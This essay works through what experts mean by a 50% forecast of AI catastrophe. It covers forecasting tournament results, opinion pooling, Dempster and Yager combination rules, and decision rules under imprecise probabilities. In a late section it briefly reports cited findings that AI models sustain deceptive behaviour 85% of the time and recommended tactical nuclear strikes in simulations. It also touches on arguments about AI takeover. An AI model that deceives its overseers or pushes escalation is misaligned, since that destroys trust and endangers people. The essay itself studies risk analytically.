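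The coarser forecasts were consistently less accurate. Rounding could have improved accuracy, because people tend to be overconfident, and rounding an overconfident 97% down to 93% can correct for that. The result didn't depend on very high or low forecasts, short deadlines or a particular scoring rule. It held for a broad range of forecasters, and the ability to make fine distinctions didn't depend on education or numeracy.

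The Brier score shows where rounding hurts. With seven equal bins, everything from about 43% to 57% becomes 50%. If an event really has a 44% chance, someone who reports 44% should expect a penalty of

0.44 × 0.56 = 0.2464

and rounding to 50% adds (0.50 − 0.44)² = 0.0036, which is about 1.5% more. The lowest bin runs from 0 to about 14%, with its middle at about 7%. Rounding a correct 2% to 7% adds only about 0.0026, but the original penalty was 0.0196, so that is an increase of 13%. Fine distinctions therefore matter least, in relative terms, around 50%. A researcher who rounds 46% to 50% loses very little, but one who says 50% for everything between 20% and 80% loses a lot.

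Vague language can do more damage than rounding. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%, but they wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". Friedman and colleagues report that the general who wrote this expected readers to take it to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable.

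These results are good evidence that numerical forecasts about complicated political events need not be arbitrary. They also suggest that practised forecasters mostly don't use 50 the way many survey respondents do, because a number chosen at random from the middle of the scale has no fine detail to lose. But the result is an average over hundreds of thousands of forecasts, and could hide a minority of empty 50s. The tournament questions could also be settled, whereas Irving's question has no date on which to check his answer.

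### A good record on short questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament lets us check whether people who forecast the near future well also agree about the distant future. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The answers to these 38 were known by 2025, and their topics included AI, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields, and both groups did much better than the public.

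Neither group foresaw how fast AI would improve. The table gives the average probabilities they had assigned to what happened. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
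| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters on all four, and they also gave a higher estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. Their better record may be a reason to trust them on extinction too. The panel's forecasts from 2026 give this some support, since experts and superforecasters agreed that rapid progress makes a catastrophe several times more likely. Anyone surprised by the speed of progress should therefore probably have raised their estimate of the risk.

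But across all the questions, a person's accuracy was almost unrelated to how likely they thought extinction was. The most accurate quarter of participants held no distinctive view of the long-run risks. There were only thirty-eight questions, and many of them rewarded assuming that things will carry on as they are, which doesn't help with forecasting extinction. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. A forecaster could do very well by betting against unlikely events without learning anything about whether people can control superintelligent AI.

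Forecasters also get little feedback on long-range forecasts. Someone who forecasts elections can see within months that her 70% was too high, and adjust, but she probably won't live long enough to check a forecast for 2100. Forecasters learn to choose between 44% and 56% on a question about North Korea partly from many earlier corrections, none of which were about human extinction.

A single outcome wouldn't settle much. Suppose one researcher gives AI catastrophe by 2100 a 50% chance, another gives it 5%, and the century ends without one. That outcome favours the lower forecast by 95 to 50, or 1.9 to 1, slightly less than the 2 to 1 by which the harmless outcome of H5N1 favoured the medical experts. A catastrophe would favour the higher forecast by 10 to 1, but there might be no survivors to compare the forecasts.

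## Combining experts' estimates when some fifties mean "I don't know"

A government that wants a single figure for the risk from AI has to combine experts' forecasts before it can learn which were right. It does this with an opinion pool, a rule for turning several people's probabilities into one. The usual pools treat every 50% as a probability, even if the expert who gave it meant "I don't know".

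Take an invented panel of 100 experts who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Eighty say 5% and twenty say 50%.

| Opinion pool | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | add up the probabilities and divide by 100 | 14% |
| Median | put the answers in order and take the middle one | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | average the log-odds and convert back | 8.7% |
| Extremized geometric mean of odds | multiply the average log-odds by 1.25, then convert back | 5% |

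The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). It is about −2.944 at 5% and exactly zero at 50%, so the panel's average is

0.8 × (−2.944) + 0.2 × 0 = −2.355

which corresponds to 8.7%.

### The case for each pool

The arithmetic mean makes sense if one expert has the right model, the others have nothing to add, and nobody can tell which expert it is. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, makes this argument and adds that averaged probabilities for a full set of exclusive outcomes always sum to 100%. Suppose three experts consider three outcomes: extinction, disempowerment and neither. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The arithmetic mean is a third for each outcome. The geometric mean of odds gives each outcome about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%.

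Rescaling the three figures makes them add up to 100%, but the result then depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew describe two forecasters who both put the chance of no rain at 50% but disagree about whether any rain will be heavy or light. If we pool their figures for all three possibilities and rescale, the chance of no rain rises to about 51.5%.

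The geometric mean of odds gives more weight to very low and very high estimates than the arithmetic mean does. If one expert says 20% and another says 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is about 10%, and it is still about 10% if the second expert says 0.001%. The geometric mean of odds falls from 1.6% to 0.16%. This is an advantage if the second expert has excellent evidence. If she is overconfident, she can lower the group's estimate as far as she likes, and a single answer of 0% makes the result zero whatever everybody else thinks.

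Careful answers have as little effect on the median as careless ones. The twenty experts who said 50% could all have said 6% or 99% instead, and the median would still be 5%. But if 51 of the 100 experts had said 50%, the median would have been 50%.

Extremizing means multiplying the average log-odds by a factor above 1, which moves the result away from 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains why this can help. Someone who believes the chance is 2% can err upwards by 20 points but not downwards, so random errors tend to pull the arithmetic mean towards 50%, though not the median or, arguably, the average log-odds. A second problem affects all three. Each forecaster knows she has seen only part of the evidence, so she stays closer to 50% than the whole group's evidence would justify.

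An expert who says 50% because she has no evidence is an extreme case of this. In the invented panel, the twenty 50s add nothing to the total log-odds but still count when we divide by 100, so the average log-odds is 80% of what it would be without them. Multiplying it by 1.25 restores 5%. But if the twenty experts really believe the odds are even, the same step discards the views of a fifth of the panel.

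There is evidence that extremizing works in general. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014), Satopää, Baron and colleagues developed a pooling method with one adjustable parameter and tested it on forecasts from more than 1,300 experts. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls averaging log-odds and then extremizing a state-of-the-art method, but *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) quotes a 1993 judgement that simple averages seem to do at least as well as more complex methods. When questions have known answers, researchers can try several extremizing factors and keep the one that scores best. They can't do this for AI catastrophe, so anyone who chooses a factor of 1.25 is guessing how many of the 50s mean "I don't know".

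### Away from what?

Moving an average away from 50% assumes that people with no evidence would start at 50%. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) describes extremizing more precisely as a move away from a prior probability. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) uses the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If forecasters there give an average of 30% for tomorrow, they have seen signs of rain, so extremizing should raise the 30%, but moving it away from 50% would lower it.

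The starting point matters a lot for the invented panel, whose geometric mean of odds is 8.7%. With a factor of 1.25, the results are:

| Prior probability of catastrophe | Extremized result |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 8.4% |
| 5% | 9.9% |
| 1% | 14% |

If everyone started at 1%, an average of 8.7% means that the group has found evidence for catastrophe, and extremizing moves the average further above 1%. But if the 50s mean "I don't know", they raised the average without evidence, and extremizing away from 1% makes that error worse. An analyst therefore needs to deal with those 50s before extremizing for any other reason.

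### A different panel with the same averages

The invented panel has a median of 5% and a mean of 14%. In AI Impacts' survey, the question about the next 100 years had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. These similar figures do not show that about a fifth of those researchers said 50%.

Suppose that 90 experts say 5% and 10 say 95%. The mean is

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 95 = 14

and the median is 5%. The geometric mean of odds is 8.7%, and extremizing it by 1.25 gives 5%, so all four results are the same as before. This happens because one answer of 5% and one of 95% have the same average as two answers of 50%, in probabilities and in log-odds. Yet nobody on this panel said 50%, and a tenth of its members are almost certain of catastrophe. To find out how many people said 50%, we have to look at the individual answers.

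### Redistributing the excess 50s

In 2002, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues developed two procedures for surveys that had already asked people to write down a number. Each procedure estimates how many 50s there would have been if respondents had used a numeric scale, then redistributes the excess 50s. They checked both on some of their own earlier data.

For a simplified version with the invented panel, suppose experiments on similar questions suggest that a scale would have produced eight 50s instead of twenty. We then have to decide where to put the 12 extra answers. If we think those 12 people would have answered like the people who didn't say 50, we move them all to 5%, and the panel's mean falls from 14% to 8.6%. If we think they could have given any number from 0 to 100, we spread them evenly across the scale, which keeps their average at 50% and the panel's mean at 14%.

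The correction thus assumes something about the beliefs of people who may not have had any. It also assumes that a scale would change this group's answers as much as it changed the answers of people in the experiments, and that the remaining 50s express real estimates. Mandel and Irwin's slider experiment casts doubt on the last assumption, because the blip at 50 remained even with a numeric scale.

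In a large survey, some of these errors may be small. The method is harder to apply to a panel of ten AI experts, because chance alone can produce what looks like an excess of 50s. If 20% of all such experts sincerely believe in even odds, we'd expect two 50s in a group of ten, but about a third of such groups would contain three or more. Moving the third 50 would often change a real opinion. Even when there is an excess, the method doesn't identify who caused it. With only ten experts, it would be easier to ask those who said 50 what they meant.

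### One expert at 5% and one at 50%

If one expert says 5% and another says 50%, the arithmetic mean is 27.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 18.7%. Both results are the same whether the second expert meant an even chance or "I don't know". Lohn describes two other rules that can account for the difference, because they combine his triplets (certainty for, certainty against, ignorance) instead of single probabilities.

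Suppose the first expert is at [0.05, 0.95, 0] and the second has carefully weighed the evidence and is at [0.5, 0.5, 0]. Both rules start by multiplying:

- The experts agree on catastrophe with weight 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025.
- They agree on no catastrophe with weight 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475.
- They contradict each other with weight 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other weights by what remains, which is also 0.5. The result is [0.05, 0.95, 0], or a 5% chance of catastrophe, so the second expert's estimate has no effect. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, giving [0.025, 0.475, 0.5], so Belief in catastrophe is 2.5% and its Plausibility is 52.5%.

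If the second expert has no evidence, with the triplet [0, 0, 1], there is no conflict and both rules leave the first expert's triplet unchanged. Yager's rule therefore gives different results for a considered 50% and one that means "I don't know", while Dempster's rule gives 5% for both.

Dempster's rule fails to distinguish them here only because the first expert admits no ignorance. Lohn suggests that an analyst who considers an expert 30% reliable should keep 30% of the expert's stated weights and count the rest as ignorance. This changes the first expert's triplet to [0.015, 0.285, 0.7], and the second expert then affects the result under either rule.

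| First expert | Second expert | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.05, 0.95, 0] | [0.5, 0.5, 0] | [0.05, 0.95, 0] | [0.025, 0.475, 0.5] |
| [0.05, 0.95, 0] | [0, 0, 1] | [0.05, 0.95, 0] | [0.05, 0.95, 0] |
| [0.015, 0.285, 0.7] | [0.5, 0.5, 0] | [0.42, 0.58, 0] | [0.36, 0.49, 0.15] |
| [0.015, 0.285, 0.7] | [0, 0, 1] | [0.015, 0.285, 0.7] | [0.015, 0.285, 0.7] |

Yager's rule gives the arithmetic mean of the two experts' estimates if neither expert admits any ignorance and we count half of the resulting conflict towards catastrophe. For the pair in the first row, that is 0.025 + 0.25, or 27.5%.

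The same stated percentages can give very different results, depending on how the analyst converts them into triplets. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each triplet is ignorance, Dempster's and Yager's rules both give a combined Belief of 32%, because each expert has some evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against it. If the rest is certainty that there won't be a catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives 4.2% and Yager's gives 3%.

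Lohn admits that the rules can produce paradoxes, and cites a famous one that the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh found in Dempster's rule. In an AI version, one expert might give extinction 99% and disempowerment 1%, while another gives "neither" 99% and disempowerment 1%. Dempster's rule then makes disempowerment certain, because it is the only outcome both experts consider possible, even though each gave it only 1%. Yager's rule gives it a Belief of 0.01% and counts the rest as ignorance.

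### When experts count as independent

Both rules are meant for independent experts. In the simplest case, this means that if we knew whether a catastrophe would happen, we couldn't learn anything more about one expert's evidence from the other's. As an example of experts who aren't independent, Lohn describes two people who review the same articles about AI and reach different conclusions. He recommends combining their estimates by logarithmic pooling, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of their odds when neither admits any ignorance.

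*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates the difference with the mystery coin. Two experts each see one toss land heads and raise their estimate of heads on the next toss to 2/3. If they watched the same toss, the combined estimate should stay at 2/3. If they watched different tosses, the coin has landed heads twice and the combined estimate should rise to 3/4, higher than either expert's own. Elkin and Pettigrew give a medical example from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor who is 97% confident about a dose learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. The colleague's opinion should make her more confident, but averaging the two figures would make her less confident.

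When experts have independent evidence, the prior matters as much as their answers. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts collect independent evidence and both end up at 25%. If they started at 50%, each found evidence against the claim, and the combined probability is 10%. If they started at 10%, each found evidence for it, and the combined probability is 50%.

The general formula for two experts is

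combined odds = (first expert's odds × second expert's odds) ÷ prior odds

For the experts at 5% and 50%, a prior of 50% gives a combined estimate of 5%, the same as Dempster's rule. A prior of 10% gives 32%, and a prior of 1% gives 84%. If an expert has moved from 1% to 50%, recording her view as [0.5, 0.5, 0] and applying Dempster's rule would be a serious mistake, because her estimate would have no effect on the result.

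The 84% is right only if the two experts share no evidence apart from the prior. AI researchers read many of the same papers and repeat each other's arguments, so multiplying their odds would count much of the evidence twice. But someone who runs experiments on deceptive models and someone who studies arms races each know things the other doesn't. The right estimate for such a pair probably lies between the results of averaging and multiplying, and we can't work out where from the two percentages alone.

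Even when two well-informed experts both say 50%, their combined knowledge may settle the question. Suppose there will be a catastrophe if and only if two companies choose the same design, and each company independently is equally likely to choose either of two designs. One expert knows the first company's choice, and the other knows the second's. Each correctly says 50%, and every pool described so far returns 50%, but if the experts told each other what they knew, they would know whether there will be a catastrophe.

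### Updating a group's estimate

Lohn prefers logarithmic pooling to averaging partly because it has a property called external Bayesianity. His footnote incorrectly describes this as meaning that the order in which we combine experts' estimates doesn't matter. He says that averaging A with B and then averaging the result with C gives a different answer from averaging A with C and B with C and then averaging those results, but the two answers are the same. For example, if A says 5%, B says 50% and C says 20%, both are 23.75%.

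Elkin and Pettigrew correctly define a pool as externally Bayesian if we get the same result whether the experts update on new shared evidence before we pool their estimates or we pool first and then update the group's estimate. Suppose the experts at 5% and 50% both learn of a result that they agree is nine times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't.

| Pool | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
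|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 61% | 77% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 67% | 67% |

A government using the arithmetic mean could get either 61% or 77% from the same experts and evidence, depending on when its staff averaged the estimates.

Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that this objection is decisive. They imagine two equally expert racegoers who disagree about whether a horse won yesterday. When they learn that it did, the one who expected it deserves more weight in predicting today's race. The same can be true here. Suppose the new result had a 90% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance otherwise. The expert at 50% thought it had a 50% chance of appearing, and the expert at 5% thought it had a 14% chance. If we weight them 50 to 14 after the result appears, their updated estimates average 77%, the same figure we get by averaging their original estimates equally and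 then updating.

This defence assumes that the 50% was a belief. If the second expert wrote 50 because she had no idea, she didn't predict the result any better than her colleague did, but her weight still increases as though she had.

### Counting colleagues twice

Experts often adjust their estimates towards other people's before anyone pools them. Hinton does this openly when he gives 10 to 20% instead of his own figure of more than 50%. If a survey averages his 10 to 20% with his colleagues' answers, it counts their opinions twice, through their own answers and through his.

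Suppose one of ten experts believes the chance is 50% and the other nine believe it is 5%, so the mean is 9.5%. If she moves halfway towards her colleagues before answering, she says 27.5%. The mean then falls to 7.25%, which gives her own view half the weight it should have.

If all ten experts move halfway towards the group's mean, the mean stays at 9.5%. But the nine now say 7.25% and she says 29.75%, so the experts seem to agree more than they do. Extremizing their estimates as if they had agreed independently would exaggerate the evidence. Revised answers from a Delphi study need particular care for this reason.

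Deference can also spread the influence of the empty 50s to experts who gave other answers. Suppose the 80 experts at 5% on the invented panel hear that the panel's mean is 14% and move halfway towards it, to 9.5%. If an analyst later discovers that all twenty 50s meant "I don't know" and removes them, the mean will be 9.5%, not the 5% it would have been without deference.

The remedy is to ask each expert for two estimates, one based on the arguments alone and one that also allows for colleagues' views. Someone pooling estimates from Hinton and his colleagues should use his first figure, more than 50%. A minister who can consult only Hinton may be better off with his second, 10 to 20%, because it also reflects the views of people she hasn't met.

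### Pooling into a range

Elkin and Pettigrew begin with three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. The arithmetic mean is 50%, although none of them thinks the chances are even. A pooled estimate can therefore be 50% even if no expert believes that figure or uses it to mean "I don't know".

The group could instead report a range of 20% to 70%, or the set of three estimates. Elkin and Pettigrew compare these two methods with the mean and the geometric mean on eight criteria, including external Bayesianity and staying between the lowest and highest estimates. The range meets seven criteria, and the set meets all eight.

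The range fails the criterion that events the experts all consider unrelated should stay unrelated when their estimates are combined. Suppose one expert gives 5% to an AI catastrophe and 5% to a recession next year, and another gives 50% to each. Both consider the events unrelated, so the first puts the chance of both happening at 0.25% and the second at 25%, which averages 12.6%. But the average for each event is 27.5%, and two unrelated events with that probability would both happen only 7.6% of the time. Averaging has created a connection that neither expert believes in. The range from 5% to 50% has the same problem because it includes the average, while the set contains only the two experts' own views.

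Ranges also lose information. The invented panel's range is 5% to 50%, and it would be the same if only one expert had said 50%. Elkin and Pettigrew also point out that an expert who knows how the group pools its estimates can deliberately submit an extreme figure and stretch the range to something like 1% to 99%. A person with no idea can stretch it by accident if she honestly reports 0 to 100% instead of 50%. If the group includes her range, the group's range becomes 0 to 100%, whatever the other 99 people know. There is no generally accepted way to give such people less weight in a range.

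Publishing the answers along with what the experts meant by them avoids these losses. For the invented panel, the published result might be one line: 80 experts said 5%, eight said 50% and considered the chances about even, and twelve said 50% but had no estimate. Readers could then calculate a mean of 14% with the twelve or 9.1% without them.

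## What the difference changes for decisions

Suppose a government can take a precaution against AI catastrophe, such as limiting how fast companies train more powerful models. Set the loss from catastrophe at 1. The precaution costs 0.05, a twentieth as much as the catastrophe, and cuts the risk by a fifth. If the risk is *p*, the government expects to lose *p* by doing nothing and

0.8*p* + 0.05

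by acting. Acting is better if *p* is above 25%.

An adviser whose credence is exactly 50% should recommend the precaution, because it lowers the expected loss from 0.5 to 0.45. She is following the expected utility rule, under which she weights the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. Another adviser also says 50%, but her credence is a range from 1% to 90%. The precaution lowers the expected loss from 0.9 to 0.77 at 90%, but raises it from 0.01 to 0.058 at 1%. She can't determine what to recommend from this calculation alone.

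If the precaution costs only 0.001, it is worth taking at any risk above 0.5%. Both advisers should then recommend it, since the whole range lies above that threshold. What an adviser means by 50% matters here only if the threshold falls inside her range.

The harm from a real precaution is hard to express on this scale, but it can be roughly estimated. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Suppose a one-year pause in AI development delayed medical advances that would have prevented all of those deaths. Counting only people alive today, the loss would be about 0.0075 of the loss from extinction. If the pause cut the risk of extinction by a fifth, it would be worthwhile at any risk above about 4%. If it cut the risk by only a hundredth, the risk would have to be above 75%. Two people who both sincerely say 50% can therefore disagree about a pause because they disagree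 about how much it would help.

### Ellsberg's urns

*Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill 2018) uses a version of Daniel Ellsberg's urns to examine whether two people with the same best guess should always make the same choice. Two urns contain only black and white balls. You have watched a million draws from the first, with the ball put back each time, and half were black. You know nothing else about the second. If your best guess for black is 50% for both urns, the expected utility rule treats them alike, as it does the fair coin and the mystery coin. But many people prefer to bet on the urn they have sampled.

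Hill thinks people can be right to let how sure they are of a probability affect their decisions. In Hill's medical example, a doctor thinks each of two patients has a two-thirds chance of a disease that calls for invasive treatment. One patient's tests all point the same way, while the other's contradict each other. The expected utility rule requires the same recommendation for both, but Hill doubts that it would be unreasonable to be more cautious with the second patient. The main objection to the rule is that, under it, how sure people are of a probability makes no difference to what they should do.

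According to Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, people who prefer known odds act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, though they don't necessarily expect the worst. But the preference may not be very strong. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for the known odds that people considered just as good as unknown ones, and found that dislike of unknown odds had only a secondary influence.

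### Judging by the worst case

Maxmin expected utility, the very cautious rule that passed Elga's test with two bets, fits the preference for known odds. A person following it picks the option whose lowest expected value across her range of probabilities is highest. If her range for black from the unsampled urn is 25% to 75%, a ticket that pays $100 for black is worth $25 to her, and so is one that pays $100 for white. With the sampled urn, either ticket is worth $50 to her.

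In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions chooses as if she were following this rule. One condition is uncertainty aversion, which means that if she finds two options equally good, she must find a random mixture of them at least as good as either. For example, she could toss a fair coin to decide whether her ticket for the unsampled urn pays out on black or on white. The ticket then has a 50% chance of winning no matter what the urn contains, so it is worth $50 to her instead of $25.

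The adviser with a range of 1% to 90% recommends the precaution because it lowers the worst expected loss from 0.9 to 0.77. She would do the same if she were sure the risk was 90%, and the usual objection to the rule is that this is too cautious. Hill adds that the rule requires the same caution whatever the stakes. Someone whose range for black is 0 to 100% would pay nothing for a ticket that could win $1 billion, which might be sensible, but she would also pay nothing if the prize were $1.

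### Mixing the worst case with the best

An adviser who judged each option by its best case would compare losses of 0.01 and 0.058 and oppose the precaution. The Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average, giving the worst case a weight of *α* (alpha) and the best case 1 − *α*. The precaution saves 0.13 in the worst case and wastes 0.048 in the best case, so the adviser recommends it if

0.13*α* > 0.048(1 − *α*)

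which means an *α* above about 27%. The obvious objection is that no evidence about AI can tell her what *α* should be.

If she sets *α* at 55%, she makes the same choice about every precaution of this kind as someone with a credence of 50%, but bets on both sides would reveal the difference. She would value a ticket that pays $100 if AI takes over at about $41, and one that pays $100 if it doesn't at about $50. Someone with an exact credence would value the two at $100 in total.

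People can also choose the option that minimises their greatest possible regret, where regret is the gap between how an option turns out and how the best option would have turned out. The adviser's greatest possible regret is 0.048 if she recommends the precaution and 0.13 if she doesn't, so she recommends it. Giustinelli and colleagues apply this rule to insurance against the cost of dementia care. They show that a person who follows it buys the insurance if the middle of her range is above the threshold, whereas someone who goes by the worst case buys it if the top of her range is. In such a yes-or-no decision, a person with a range of 10% to 90% who goes by regret acts as if her credence were 50%. But adding an option that she wouldn't choose can change her choice among the others, which seems irrational.

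These rules all use the range, so we can misjudge what a person would support if we know only her first answer. Suppose a researcher says 50%, then gives a range of 10% to 30% when asked a follow-up question, as some people did about dementia. Under any of these rules, she should oppose a precaution with a threshold of 40%, but a government that relied on her 50% would take it.

### When a rule permits both choices

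Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule, E-admissibility, in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974). It permits any option that is best under at least one probability in a person's range. Doing nothing is best at 1% and acting is best at 90%, so the adviser may recommend either.

Levi's rule does exclude some compromises. Suppose a half measure costs 0.03 and cuts the risk by a tenth. Doing nothing is better than the half measure at any risk below 30%, and the full precaution is better than the half measure at any risk above 20%. The half measure is therefore never the best option, so Levi's rule forbids it. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares this rule with others, including maximality, which rejects an option only if some single alternative is better at every probability in the range. Maximality therefore permits the half measure.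 If a minister has one adviser at 1% and another at 90%, neither adviser would recommend the half measure, though the minister may be tempted to choose it as a compromise.

The main objection to Levi's rule is that it gives no advice when people most need it. The philosopher Jon Williamson argues that probability ranges therefore lead to paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that ranges are partly meant to represent cases in which someone can't rank the options. This is a good defence of ranges as a description of belief, but it doesn't help a minister who has to choose, since doing nothing is one of the options. The rule also seems to let a government pay for a precaution one year and abandon it the next, before it has had any effect, because each decision is permissible at the time.

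### More confidence for higher stakes

In *Confidence and decision* (2013), Hill proposed that the larger the stakes, the more confidence people should have in a probability judgement before they rely on it. On this view, a person has several probability ranges, each inside the next. An adviser might have a best guess of exactly 50%, be fairly confident that the risk is between 30% and 70%, and be very confident only that it is between 1% and 90%. She uses the best guess for trivial decisions and the widest range for the most important ones. She can then apply the worst-case rule to the range she has chosen.

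The precaution that costs 0.05 has a threshold of 25%. If being fairly confident is enough for this decision, she should recommend the precaution, because everything from 30% to 70% is above the threshold. If she needs the widest range, the worst-case rule still favours the precaution, but a rule that requires the same choice to be best at every probability in the range gives no answer. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, suggests that she can still choose, either by relying only on beliefs in which she is confident enough or by falling back on her less confident ones.

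Hill also separates what people believe from how cautious they are. In his example, Ann and Bob have the same beliefs about the unsampled urn, and each is considering a bet with $1 billion at stake. Ann uses the range from 0 to 100% for the chance of black, while Bob relies on a range of 25% to 75%, in which both have less confidence. They differ only in how willing they are to act on limited confidence. In public decisions, Hill wants experts to supply the ranges and policymakers to decide how much confidence the decision requires. If an AI expert reports only "1% to 90%", a minister can't tell whether the range is wide because the evidence is poor or because the expert is cautious.

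This is hard to apply to AI because someone has to decide how large the stakes are. If the stakes depend on the worst possible outcome, every decision about AI, even whether to fund a small study, calls for the widest range, because extinction is possible whatever the government does. If they depend on how much the options differ, a cheap precaution requires less confidence. Hill's 2016 paper allows for different measures, so the choice between them still has to be made.

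The table shows how the price of a precaution affects the disagreement between the rules. Each precaution cuts the risk by a fifth, and the range is 1% to 90%.

| Cost | Worth taking if the risk is above | Credence of exactly 50% | Worst case | Best case | Least regret | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5% | act | act | act | act | act |
| 0.05 | 25% | act | act | don't | act | either |
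| 0.15 | 75% | don't | act | don't | don't | either |
| 0.19 | 95% | don't | don't | don't | don't | don't |

### What research is worth

The discussion so far has assumed that the government must choose at once. If it can wait, the meaning of the 50% matters even to people who have exact credences and maximize expected utility.

Suppose a full safeguard would remove the risk completely and cost 0.3. At 50%, the government should buy it, since it would otherwise expect to lose 0.5. But it could first pay for research that will reveal the risk to be either 5% or 95%, with equal chance. If the risk turns out to be 5%, the government does without the safeguard and expects to lose 0.05. If it turns out to be 95%, the government buys the safeguard and loses 0.3. Before the research starts, the expected loss is

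0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.175

so the research is worth up to 0.125. If the 50% wouldn't move whatever the research found, the research would be worth nothing, because the government would buy the safeguard anyway.

The estimate also has to move far enough to change the decision. If the research could only reveal a risk of 40% or 60%, the government would buy the safeguard in both cases. A researcher who says "50%, but after a month of reading I'd expect to move by about 20 points" would end up at about 30% or 70%. At 30%, the safeguard costs exactly as much as the expected loss it prevents, so her month of reading would not improve this decision.

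The worst-case rule can badly undervalue research. An adviser who follows it with a range of 5% to 95% would advise against paying anything for research that could remove most of her uncertainty. In the worst case, the research is certain to reveal a risk of 95%, and the government then buys the safeguard and loses 0.3, just as it would have without the research.

The adviser might even prefer not to have free information, as the puzzle with the oracle's coin shows. Before she sees a sentence, a ticket that pays $100 for heads is worth $50 to her. Afterwards, its worst-case value is $5, whichever sentence she sees.

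Research on AI risk rarely gives answers as clear as 5% or 95%. Lohn mentions evidence that AI models keep up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, and a study in which models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. These measured frequencies remove some ignorance, but he says experts still don't know when a model would start to deceive people, or how far leaders would defer to an AI system's advice in a real crisis.

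### If the answer comes too late

Irving's claim that the main debates will stay open until it is too late affects the value of waiting. Suppose the government waits for the research before it decides on the full safeguard, and *q* is the chance that the results arrive in time. If they don't, it faces the 50% risk unprotected. Its expected loss is

0.175*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*)

which is lower than the safeguard's cost of 0.3 only if *q* is above about 62%. If Irving is right, *q* is far lower than that, and the government should buy the safeguard now. It then makes no difference, under the expected utility rule, whether his 50% would have moved after a few more years of research.

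His claim has some support. Reed reports his view that AI companies have plausible plans for keeping their systems safe but little evidence that the plans will work for superintelligence, because all the evidence comes from models that are less capable than humans in important respects. Researchers also disagree about basic arguments. On a podcast, Irving's former DeepMind colleague Rohin Shah said he was a little less worried because companies will mostly train models on tasks lasting a week or perhaps a month, which is too short for taking over the world to be a useful strategy. Irving told 80,000 Hours that this was "a completely wrong argument". The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration also expected to learn little by 2030 that would bring their views closer.

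Irving allows that superintelligence could take another 10 to 20 years, which would leave more time for research. Research can also be worth funding even if it changes no one's estimate. Reducing the cost of the safeguard from 0.3 to 0.1 would save 0.2 even if the risk without the safeguard stayed at 50%.

A pause could give the research more time. Suppose it costs 0.02, prevents a catastrophe while it lasts, and leaves the safeguard available afterwards. If the research succeeds, the government acts on the result, and if not, it buys the safeguard. Its expected loss is

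0.02 + 0.175*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*)

which is below 0.3 if *q* is above 16%. The pause is therefore worthwhile with a much lower chance of success than waiting without one. But if the research has no chance of settling anything, even during a pause, the government should skip the pause and buy the safeguard.

### Unreliable numbers and ignorance as policy arguments

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base costly restrictions on estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. Their argument is strong for the precaution that costs 0.05, because the choice between 20% and 50% determines the policy, and the evidence can't settle that choice if it is compatible with anything from 1% to 90%.

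But a government that rejects the precaution because it isn't worth the cost also relies on an estimate of the risk, since rejecting it makes sense only if the risk is below 25%.

Unreliable estimates matter less when a precaution has only small downsides, but people can still disagree about whether to take it. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 0.12%. If the catastrophe counts as a loss of 1, a precaution that cuts that risk by a fifth lowers the expected loss by 0.00024, which doesn't justify the precaution if it causes a loss of 0.001.

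Other people argue that ignorance about extinction is itself a reason for caution. Lohn expects that great ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" that motivate more aggressive policies. But ignorance alone would justify the same policies against many other disasters. If an expert has no evidence for or against an AI catastrophe, its Plausibility is 100%, as is that of any other disaster nobody has evidence about. If a government spent 5% of a disaster's cost on guarding against each of 21 equally costly disasters, it would spend more than one of them would cost. The government needs some positive evidence, such as signs that models deceive people, to single out AI.

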